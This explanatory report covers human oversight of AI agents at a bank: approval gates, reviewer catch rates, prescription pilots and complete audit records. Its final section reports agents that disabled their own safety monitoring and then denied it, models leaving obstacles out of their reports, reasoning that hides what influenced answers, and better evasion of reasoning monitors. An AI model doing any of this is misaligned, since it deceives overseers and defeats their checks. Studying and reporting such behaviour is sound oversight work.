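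If a person must approve everything, nobody has to predict which actions are dangerous, and even unfamiliar actions wait for review. The disadvantage is the number of requests. Ana's case has four write actions, so reviewing them at €4 each costs €16. With 1,000 such cases a day, staff would face 4,000 requests, and a quarter of them might be acknowledgements that a complaint has arrived. Reviewers who approve those by reflex may do the same with a limit increase.

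Builders who are tired of prompts will then want to relax the default, but they may not be responsible for the refund policy. If the refund tool has an amount field, an administrator could use the parameter limits to cap it at €100 for every agent, and a builder's approval settings wouldn't affect the cap. A person would then need to make Ana's €180 refund another way.

Sorting actions by risk lets reviewers spend their time on the cases that need them. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer describes this approach in insurance claims. An agent extracts information from the documents and compares it with the customer's coverage, and the insurer then applies its existing rules. Routine claims proceed automatically, and unusual ones go to a person. Wehmeyer runs Taktile, which sells software for such decisions. The weakness of this approach is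 that a dangerous action goes through without review if the rules class it as routine.

The most permissive option is to let the agent act, check a sample afterward and reverse any errors. Customers get their answers at once, and this can be the best choice when errors are small and reversible. But sampling often misses rare errors. If a fault affects five customers and the bank checks a random 10% of cases, it has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing all five. The bank also can't undo a disclosure of customer information.

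Sorting actions by risk seems the best general policy, and it can include the other two. A bank can require a person to approve every action while an agent is new, then move the types of action that prove safe into a group where only a sample is checked.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is testing a gradual reduction in physician review with Nolla Health, whose AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Only the first stage would count as meaningful review under Utah's draft law.

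The looser stages are easier to defend because the system can do so little. It treats only adults, doesn't cover severe acne, offers no oral medication and must choose from treatments approved in advance. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) confines Nolla to the services in its proposal, and any change needs the written agreement of all parties. The agreement also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. A bank could limit scope in the same way. If its agent has earned permission to refund duplicate charges without approval, that permission shouldn't extend to goodwill payments.

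The state can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review, which a state agreement can't waive. Similarly, a bank can raise its refund threshold but can't change its customers' legal rights.

Doctronic's pilot also has stages. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary. The company and the state signed their agreement in October 2025. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a practitioner was still authorising every request more than a year later.

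Utah's medical licensing board recommended in April 2026 that the state suspend the Doctronic AI prescribing pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. State officials replied that they vet each company's safety plan and consult specialists, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. Part of the dispute is whether a renewal can ever be classified as routine. If the board is right that it can't, a low error rate on "routine" renewals doesn't resolve its objection.

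### Evidence for loosening a gate

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. They may therefore have disagreed in up to 20 of 500 cases, and the figure doesn't show how serious those disagreements were. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the reported differences between Doctronic's AI and clinicians ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". A bank needs to grade errors by severity in a similar way, because in a simple error count, a refund that arrives a day late counts the same as a payment to a thief.

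Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic reports each month how often physicians agreed with the system's acceptances and, separately, with its denials. It also submits random samples of cases and reports complaints and harm to patients. The separate rates matter because an overall figure can hide failures on one type of case. Qwen2.5, for example, was 74.1% accurate overall but failed completely on the mandatory cases.

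Agreement between a reviewer and an agent can also mean that the reviewer didn't look closely. Wehmeyer recommends testing agents on past cases whose correct outcome is known. For Ana's bank, these should include cases where the right answer was to ask a person. He also suggests tracking how often staff correct the agent in live use and whether the balance of approvals and refusals shifts. The share of cases the agent handles alone is a poor measure of success, because it also rises when the agent approves bad loans.

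Deciding how good the results must be is harder. In Tanner's article, Brian Anderson, head of the industry group Coalition for Health AI, asks whether 95% or 80% accuracy is enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and says nobody knows. The cost rule gives a bank at least a partial answer. A review costs more than it saves when the error rate is below *k* / (*L* × *c*), which is about 3.2% for the €180 refund and 0.19% for the €3,000 limit increase.

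The bank can then work out how many cases it needs. If it finds no errors in *n* independent cases, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. The bank would therefore need about 95 refunds without an error, but about 1,575 limit increases. By the same calculation, 100 acne patients without a serious error would show only that such errors affect fewer than about 3% of patients. These numbers hold only if the bank would have noticed every error and future cases resemble the tested ones.

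The bank should also practise reversing actions before it relies on reversal. Staff could make a wrong refund on a test account and measure how long it takes someone to notice and recover the money.

The evidence applies to the agent the bank tested. If the vendor replaces the model, or the bank gives the agent a new tool, the old error rate may no longer hold, and the bank should restore the gate until it has repeated the tests. It should also restore the gate immediately if staff corrections rise or a new type of fraud appears. Utah can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason. Whoever owns the refund policy at Ana's bank should be able to restore a gate just as quickly, without first proving that the agent caused a loss.

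## How well human reviewers catch an agent's errors

The estimate that reviewing a €3,000 limit increase saves €42 assumes that reviewers catch 70% of the agent's errors. If they catch only 10%, the saving falls to €6. More generally, if a share *p* of the agent's actions are wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of those, the share of all actions that are wrong and still go through is

*p* × (1 − *c*).

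If reviewers catch none of the agent's errors (*c* = 0), the approval gate protects nobody, however well the bank has built it. The bank therefore needs to know its catch rate, which it can't work out by counting approvals.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can affect even a reviewer's first case. For example, the agent writes that Ana's income supports a limit of €5,000, and Jonas finds the summary convincing, so he doesn't check how old the income figure is.

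Approval fatigue is a loss of attention caused by too many approval requests. Even a reviewer who doesn't trust the agent may, by the two-hundredth request, click "approve" before reading the amount. South calls this consent fatigue when it happens to users who must repeatedly authorise an agent.

Fatigue and trust in a convincing summary need different remedies. Sending Jonas fewer requests should reduce his fatigue, but it won't make him doubt a convincing summary. Better evidence might, but only if he is still reading the requests.

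Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. In Ana's case, it could lead Jonas to refuse a refund she is owed.

### Lending and hiring professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran the largest experiment on a task close to a customer decision. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy in 2023. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they could keep or return borrowed money. The bankers' pay depended on how much a borrower they chose had returned.

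About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI system that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest had advice from a "fair" one that did not. The researchers warned the second group that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals were as likely to follow it as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those advised by the generic system, which strongly favoured men, tended to favour men too.

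Even when the AI system graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, although the professionals still absorbed some of the prejudice in the advice.

The experiment is a good reason not to assume that a warning and a qualified reviewer are enough. It differs from the decision on Ana's credit limit because it used a game with payments of a few euros and tested biased recommendations, not an outdated income figure. In its summary, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI system and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

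### People approving an agent's actions

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much reviewers' ability to catch an agent's errors depends on what they can see. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse 12 agent actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless. Similarly, the agent at Ana's bank might copy Ben's purchases into a file about the disputed charge, then ask to send that file to the shop.

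Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Faulty requests caught | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

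With the short description, reviewers missed more than half of the faulty requests. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Organising it better may have helped too, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. With each of the fuller screens, reviewers missed 7 of 30 faults that depended on a chain of earlier steps.

People without technical training did about as well in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action stopped about 60% of those seven and spent roughly eight seconds on each decision.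 Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since 30 of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but which does little harm. Excluding that call, they stopped 68%.

Checking an agent's finished work isn't necessarily easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, employees of a large technology firm worked with a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a food order, although the basket contained only two. In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.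 Jonas could likewise accept a wrong result because the agent's account of how it checked Ana's income seems reasonable.

### Permission requests in a coding agent

Anthropic has much more data, but it comes from programming. For a long time, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. An early post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

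If 2% of requests are faulty, a perfect reviewer approves 98%. A high approval rate alone therefore doesn't prove that nobody reads the requests, though people often treat it as proof.

Anthropic also measured directly how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain all the misses, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

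It is hard to say how far this applies to customer service. The testers had come to write code rather than review requests, and they weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command couldn't harm anything they cared about. Jonas reviews refunds as part of his job and has to answer for them. Two identical charges are also easier to understand than a line of code. But a developer usually knows what the task is for, while Jonas may be seeing the customer's account for the first time. The data make it plausible that attention also falls over a long shift at a bank, but they aren't evidence that bank staff would catch only 14% of errors.

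According to Anthropic, users reject only 3% of Claude's requests for single actions but 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. Some users who reject a plan probably just prefer a different approach. But people evidently engage more with a plan than with a single step, which somewhat supports letting Jonas review Ana's three requests together.

The catch rates vary widely between experiments:

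| Experiment | Share of requests that were faulty | Faulty requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Half | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | Half | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic | One per session | 14% |

People caught the smallest share of errors in the tasks where errors were rarest. The tasks differ too much to show that rarity was the cause, but the pattern is a reason to be wary of the higher catch rates, because a bank would not let an agent that was wrong half the time deal with its customers.

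### 500 requests a day

Suppose the bank's agent sends 500 actions a day for approval, and each review takes three minutes. The reviews would take 25 staff hours a day. If 2% of the requests are faulty, there are ten errors a day. With a catch rate of 70%, reviewers would miss three of them. With the 14% catch rate from Anthropic's test, they would miss eight or nine.

The bank might want to halve the time per request or the number of requests. The catch rates in this table are invented to illustrate what could happen:

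| Change | Catch rate | Staff hours | Errors that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 25 | 3 |
| 90 seconds per request | 50% | 12.5 | 5 |
| Half the requests, chosen at random | 80% | 12.5 | 6 |
| Half the requests, containing nine of the ten errors | 80% | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| The same half, with six minutes per request | 90% | 25 | 1.9 |

Halving the number of requests can raise or lower the number of errors caught, depending on which requests the bank drops. If the remaining requests contain a share *r* of all the errors, and reviewers catch a share *c* of those, they stop *r* × *c* of all errors. If nine of the ten errors are still in the queue, reviewers must catch at least 78% of them to stop as many as before. If the bank picks the requests at random, *r* is only 0.5, and even perfect reviewers would stop fewer errors than before.

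Reviewers also refuse correct actions. With the best screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, they refused 14% of correct requests. At that rate, the bank would hold up about 70 correct actions a day to stop seven wrong ones. Reviewers who know that errors are rare would probably refuse fewer correct actions, but they might also miss more errors.

### Doubts among financial supervisors

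A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in a system's decisions, usually by approving its output before it takes effect. A Bank of England summary of industry roundtables (2026) notes that the rise of agents challenges this concept. Members of a group that advises the Bank on AI likewise said that keeping a human in the loop may become increasingly strained (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

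Officials have expressed similar doubts. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, had suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop. A month later, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person check everything an agent does. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her calling for more sophisticated governance and accountability.

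None of this justifies abolishing approvals. Breeden objected to relying on a person for every action, and the FSB wants more human oversight of agents. In October it called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

Many people in finance still defend keeping a human in the loop. In *AI assistants for human overseers?*, Bowie (2026) describes a Bloomberg event where speakers emphasised its importance, though he asks how long the practice will last. One argument for it is that a named reviewer keeps responsibility clear. If a reviewer approves a refund, the bank knows whom to ask about it, and the reviewer expects to be asked.

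That is an advantage, but it doesn't make Jonas better at finding errors. In an eight-hour day at three minutes per request, he would review 160 requests, about three of them faulty. If he caught 70% of the faulty ones, he would still approve roughly one a day. He didn't choose the number of requests or design the screen, so it would be unfair to hold him solely responsible. The bank could make Jonas answerable for each decision and a manager answerable for the catch rate. The manager would need the power to change the workload, the screen and the rules that send cases to review.

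### Fewer requests and better evidence

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests that sending reviewers fewer requests should reduce fatigue in long sessions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, also proposes that developers read requests less closely as the number in a session grows, but leaves this hypothesis for others to test.

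In Yan's experiment, sending people fewer requests didn't help them stop more of the actions that went too far. For a second group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions automatically and sent the other ten to participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants stopped 54% of the seven, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed all 18 actions. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four types of action. This reduced the requests from 18 to about 11, but the group stopped only 40% of the excessive actions. Participants had mostly chosen "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, for reasons the experiment doesn't explain. Decisions took an average of less than three minutes per participant, so fatigue had little time to build up. Fewer requests may well help someone who reviews all day, but they won't help much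 when reviewers trust the agent too much.

The evidence for showing reviewers more relevant facts is better, mainly because of the first three screens tested by Hossain and colleagues. Making the agent's work easier to follow is not enough. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) found that a diagram of the agent's steps helped people find errors that were visible in those steps, but barely helped them spot a wrong detail in a CV. Similarly, a diagram of Ana's case would not reveal that her income figure is out of date, so Jonas needs to see the figure and its date.

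The bank could also show Jonas this evidence and have him record his own answer before he sees the agent's recommendation, which should then influence him less. None of these experiments compared this order with showing the recommendation first, although the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues gave no verdict, so reviewers had to reach their own. The extra step takes time, so it makes more sense for credit decisions than for refunds.

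### Test errors, second reviewers and minimum times

Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine argue that the EU's AI Act should require tests of human oversight. In their experiment, people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They also mention successes, such as child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. Since oversight works in some settings and fails in others, a bank can't assume its reviewers will catch errors at the rate found in another study.

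The bank can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some, as Anthropic did. It would occasionally put a false request into Jonas's queue, such as a refund for two purchases that only look like a double charge. The request must be disconnected from the payment system so that no money moves if he approves it. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between about 61% and 79%. This estimate applies to real errors only if the planted ones resemble them, so the bank should base the planted errors on mistakes the agent has made.

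Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. In the example, adding ten a day would mean that a reviewer saw an error about once in every 26 requests instead of once in 50. However, Anthropic planted only one error per session and didn't test the effect on alertness. The bank should tell staff that it uses such tests, and should respond to the results first by changing workload and training. Otherwise reviewers may protect themselves by refusing anything unusual.

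A second reviewer looks very effective on paper. If two people each catch 70% of errors independently, together they catch

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%,

and fewer than one of the ten daily errors goes through. In practice, both may miss the same hard cases, and each may rely on the other to look closely. The second review also adds up to 25 staff hours a day. For limit increases it may be worth the cost, provided that the second reviewer can't see the first one's answer.

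A minimum review time is easy to introduce, but the evidence for it is weak. Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study took longer and caught more errors when they had more to read. But they were faster with the best screen than with the one before it, so time alone doesn't explain the results. If the "approve" button stays grey for 30 seconds, Jonas can read his email while he waits. Review times are more useful as a warning sign. If he approves a limit increase in four seconds, his manager can be fairly sure that he hasn't read the file.

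### A model as the first reviewer

In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, and its performance didn't decline over a session. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the check the default, so it had an interest in a good result. In an earlier, harder test by Anthropic, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

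In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but accepted consent that didn't cover the action. FORGE's airline rules have a similar weakness with customers' confirmations. Anthropic writes that the check can't simply replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

A person who reviews after such a check may add very little. In the large test, the check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those. The check and the testers together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Jonas would be more useful if he could use information that the check can't, for example by phoning Ana or asking the shop what she bought.

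If a check worked as well on the bank's 500 requests, it would catch about nine of the ten errors and wrongly flag two sound requests. Jonas could spend half an hour on each of those 11 and finish within a day. But nobody has shown that a check performs this well on customer cases, and bank policy or the law may still require a person to review some requests that it doesn't flag. This creates a new risk of automation bias, because Jonas may assume that a request without a flag is sound. The bank should therefore plant some of its test errors among the unflagged requests.

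## What a complete record of an agent's actions contains

Even if Jonas reviews Ana's case carefully, he will probably have forgotten it when Ben complains about the new address three months later, so the bank will have to rely on what its systems stored at the time. These systems usually store a great deal, but engineers set up most of those records to find faults, so they may not show who approved an action or under which rule.

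### Logs, traces, audit records and explanations

| | What it is | Example from Ana's refund |
|---|---|---|
| Log | One program's running list of events | "10:13:07 refund request succeeded" |
| Trace | The linked records of all steps in one task, across every system involved | The lookup, the policy check, the approval and the payment, in order |
| Audit record | A lasting, tamper-evident entry that shows who did what, under which authority and policy | The agent refunded €180 on Jonas's authority, and he approved it under version 14 of the refund policy |
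| Explanation | An account, written for a person, of why something happened | "The shop charged you twice for one purchase" |

A trace can supply most of the material for an audit record but can't replace it, because firms often keep only a sample of their traces and delete them after a few weeks. A sample is enough to find a slow database, but it may not include a particular customer's refund. A model's explanation of an action can also be wrong even when every record behind it is correct, for example if the model gives the wrong reason from an accurate file.

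### Seven questions for an outsider

A record is complete if an outsider, such as an external auditor, can use it to answer these questions without relying on the memory of staff or on the agent's own account:

- Who asked for the action?
- Which agent acted?
- Under whose authority did it act?
- What data did it use?
- Which version of the policy applied?
- Who approved the action?
- What changed?

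A full record of Ana's refund, with invented values, could look like this:

| Field | Value | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | `case-0412` | Which other records belong to this refund |
| Time | 2 November 2026, 10:13:07 UTC | Which permissions and rules were in force |
| Requester | Ana, signed in to the banking app, message 88213 | Who asked |
| Agent | `case-agent`, version 3.2, with the exact model version | Which agent acted |
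| Authority | Jonas, scope `refund.create`, token identifier | Under whose authority it acted |
| Data | Transactions 5501 and 5502, as read at 10:00 | What data it used |
| Policy | Refund policy, version 14, rule "above €100", result "review" | Which version of the policy applied |
| Approval | Jonas, 10:12, with a hash of the parameters and evidence on his screen | Who approved, and what that person saw |
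| Change | €180 credited to the joint account, balance before and after, payment reference | What changed |
| Previous hash | `9c07…` | Whether anyone has altered the record since |

Jonas appears twice because he delegated the case to the agent and later approved the refund. If the record had only one field for a name, nobody could tell whether he looked at the refund.

The data field has to preserve what the agent read at the time. Suppose that on 5 November the shop adds a note saying Ana bought two items. If the record links only to the current transaction page, an auditor will see the note and may conclude that Jonas overlooked it. The record also needs the agent's version so that, if version 3.2 turns out to misread duplicate charges, the bank can find every other refund that version proposed.

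The bank should also record reads and refused requests, even though neither changes anything. If the policy check stops the agent from reading Ben's salary, that attempt may be the first sign of a prompt injection.

### One identifier across four systems

Ana's refund passes through the agent's program, the CRM, the approval service and the payment service, and each keeps its own records. To connect them, the agent's program creates a trace identifier when Ana's message arrives. It includes the identifier in every request, and each system copies it into its own records and passes it on. Each event also gets its own identifier and a reference to the event that caused it, so an auditor can reconstruct the case as a tree:

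```
case-0412
├── agent: read Ana's message
├── CRM: find the two €180 charges
├── agent: propose refund of €180
│   ├── policy decision point: send to review
│   ├── approval service: Jonas approves
│   └── payment service: make refund
└── agent: draft reply to Ana
```

W3C Trace Context, an established web standard, defines how systems pass such identifiers to each other. If one system fails to pass the identifier on, the trace breaks in two. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) describes this problem with tool servers that use MCP. The agent and the server produce separate, unconnected traces unless both support the standard.

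The trace is also likely to break at the approval step, because Jonas may answer two hours later on his phone. The approval service therefore has to save the trace identifier with the suspended call. If it doesn't, the bank can try to match records by time and amount, but this fails when two customers get €180 refunds in the same minute.

A trace identifier links records but doesn't prove who created them, because any program can copy it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) suggests putting the identifier inside the signed access token, next to the chain of people and agents involved, so that the signature protects it too.

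### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software records and exports traces, which are made up of timed steps called spans. Since 2024, a group within the project has worked on conventions for generative AI that give fields common names, so that different tools can read each other's traces. An agent's trace typically has one span for the whole task, one for each model call and one for each tool call.

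The conventions are unfinished, but vendors are already using them. They moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry. On 4 December, Holloran (2026) wrote in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that everything in the repository was still marked "Development" and that field names could change. Anthropic's Claude Platform began exporting agent traces through OpenTelemetry in October as a public beta (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*).

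Numbers recorded under the same field name can measure different things. Holloran's example is the field for how much text a model took in. The convention includes text the provider had already cached, as does OpenAI's count, but Anthropic's count leaves it out. A firm that copies both providers' numbers into that field will think some calls cost almost nothing.

The conventions cover only some of the seven questions. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in a version from before the move, lists fields for the model and for the agent's name, identifier and version. It has none for the approver, the policy version or the person whose authority the agent uses. The bank can add its own fields for these, but other firms' tools won't recognise them.

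Default traces also omit messages and tool-call arguments, because these are likely to contain personal data. A default trace of Ana's case would show that the refund tool ran at 10:13 and how long it took, but not the amount or the account.

### Audit rules in two IETF drafts

The draft on agent authentication by Kasselman and colleagues requires durable, tamper-evident audit records. At a minimum, these must contain:

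- the authenticated agent identifier;
- the person or system the agent acts for, if there is one;
- the resource or tool;
- the requested action and the authorisation decision;
- the time and an identifier that links related events;
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision;
- any later revocation or corrective step, and its cause.

A record with every item on this list would settle the dispute over whether Jonas or the agent changed the address. But the list doesn't explicitly require the policy version, the approver's name or the values before and after the change, so a record could meet the draft's requirements and still fail the test above.

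Kühlewind and Birkholz divide the material into four types of record that share a trace identifier. For Ana's case, an interaction record would contain her message or Jonas's approval, and an action record would contain the refund as the payment service received it. A delegation record would show that the case agent handed the address change to another agent. An authorisation transition record would show each change in the agent's permissions, such as one beginning or expiring. By reading the transitions in order, an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

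The proposal is most useful when several firms are involved. In its example, a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The request had passed from the user's agent to a booking agency's agent and then to an airline's agent. Without linked records from all three, the user can't tell whom to ask for a refund. The proposal is an individual draft from September 2026, and its field names are placeholders.

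### Salesforce's audit trails

Commercial systems already cover parts of the record. In Salesforce, an administrator can turn on history tracking for up to 20 fields per type of record. Salesforce then stores the old value, new value, time and user for each change, and keeps this history for 18 to 24 months, or longer with a paid add-on. A separate audit trail for Salesforce's AI features can store the prompts sent to the model and its responses.

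For Ben's complaint, the field history would show the old and new addresses, but only one user per change. If that user is Jonas, the bank would need the AI trail to find out that an agent was involved. It would also have to add the policy version and any approval Jonas gave outside Salesforce. Before relying on these trails, the bank could run a test case and try to answer the seven questions from the stored data.

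### Hash chaining

A complete record is of little use if someone can quietly edit it. Hash chaining makes edits visible by computing each entry's hash from the new record and the previous entry's hash. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues use this formula in VeriWeave Govern:

*h*ᵢ = SHA256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *R*ᵢ),

where *R*ᵢ is the new record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and ∥ means that the program joins the two. SHA256 is a standard function for computing hashes.

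Suppose an employee approved a fraudulent refund and later edits the record so that Jonas appears as the approver. With invented, shortened hashes, the chain would change like this:

| Entry | Record | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes refund | `4f1a` | `4f1a` |
| 2 | Approver (edited) | `9c07` | `e2b5` |
| 3 | Payment service makes refund | `71d3` | `0a68` |

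If the employee changes only the name, an auditor who recomputes entry 2 gets `e2b5` and sees that it doesn't match the stored `9c07`. If the employee also replaces `9c07` with `e2b5`, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash depended on `9c07`. To hide the edit, the employee has to recompute every later hash.

Someone who controls the whole store can rewrite the chain of hashes within seconds, and the new chain will be consistent. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore require that the latest hash be protected outside the store or authenticated with a secret key. If a bank sends the latest hash to an outside organisation every hour, a rewritten chain will end in a different hash from the one that organisation holds. Entries added since the last hourly copy can still be changed without detection. A secret key protects those entries too, but only if the person who controls the store can't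 get the key.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a more formal version, in which a separate transparency log issues a receipt for each important record. Once the bank has a receipt, nobody can credibly deny that the record existed in that form. They suggest registering records with several logs to protect against a dishonest log operator.

None of this detects an action that was never recorded. The bank can look for such gaps by comparing its systems each day. If the payment service made 412 refunds and the audit store contains 411, one refund is missing from the record. A chain also doesn't detect an entry that was false when it was written.

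### Replaying a decision

An auditor may want to check whether the policy engine was right to send Ana's refund to review. If the engine uses fixed rules, the auditor can replay the decision exactly. According to Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, the replay requires the original request, policy version, evidence checks and evaluation time.

A complete record includes the evaluation time, which is easy to overlook. The bank's rule against using income data more than twelve months old allows an agent to use a figure that is eleven months old. An auditor who replays that decision three months later with the current date will get a refusal and may wrongly conclude that the engine failed.

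A language model's output is much harder to reproduce. The model usually picks its words partly at random, and the vendor may have replaced it since. Greptime notes that a firm can request a model by its general name and get an answer from a particular dated version, so the record needs to include the version that answered. Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but OpenTelemetry says only that requests with the same seed are "more likely" to return the same result.

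Turning off a model's randomness doesn't guarantee identical answers either. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the same prompt to a model 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that the server grouped requests differently depending on how busy it was, which slightly changed the arithmetic. With modified software, all 1,000 answers were identical. A bank that runs its own model could make the same changes, but it can't control a vendor's servers.

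The bank should therefore store the model's output when the model produces it. Running the model again can still show how much its recommendation varies. If the agent recommends refusing Ana's limit increase in 40 of 100 repeats, the bank learns that the recommendation was close to a coin toss, but not why the original run came out as it did.

### Why an agent's own account is not enough

A complete record can't rely solely on the agent's own account of what it did, though that would be much easier to collect. Even an accurate agent can report only what reached its input. If the payment service's reply gets lost, the agent may report a failure when the customer already has the money. If a planted instruction has taken control of the agent, the attacker can influence the report as well as the action.

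Agents also give false or incomplete accounts of their actions when no attacker is involved. In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. In November, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

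The reasoning a model writes before it answers may leave out something that influenced the answer, so it isn't necessarily better evidence than a report written afterward. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, for example that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. An agent could similarly write that Ana's income was too irregular when the deciding factor was a remark in an old staff note.

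Both of those models are old, and the hints were easy to use without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models have more trouble hiding their reasons when a task is too hard to do without written reasoning. That may be changing, because the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

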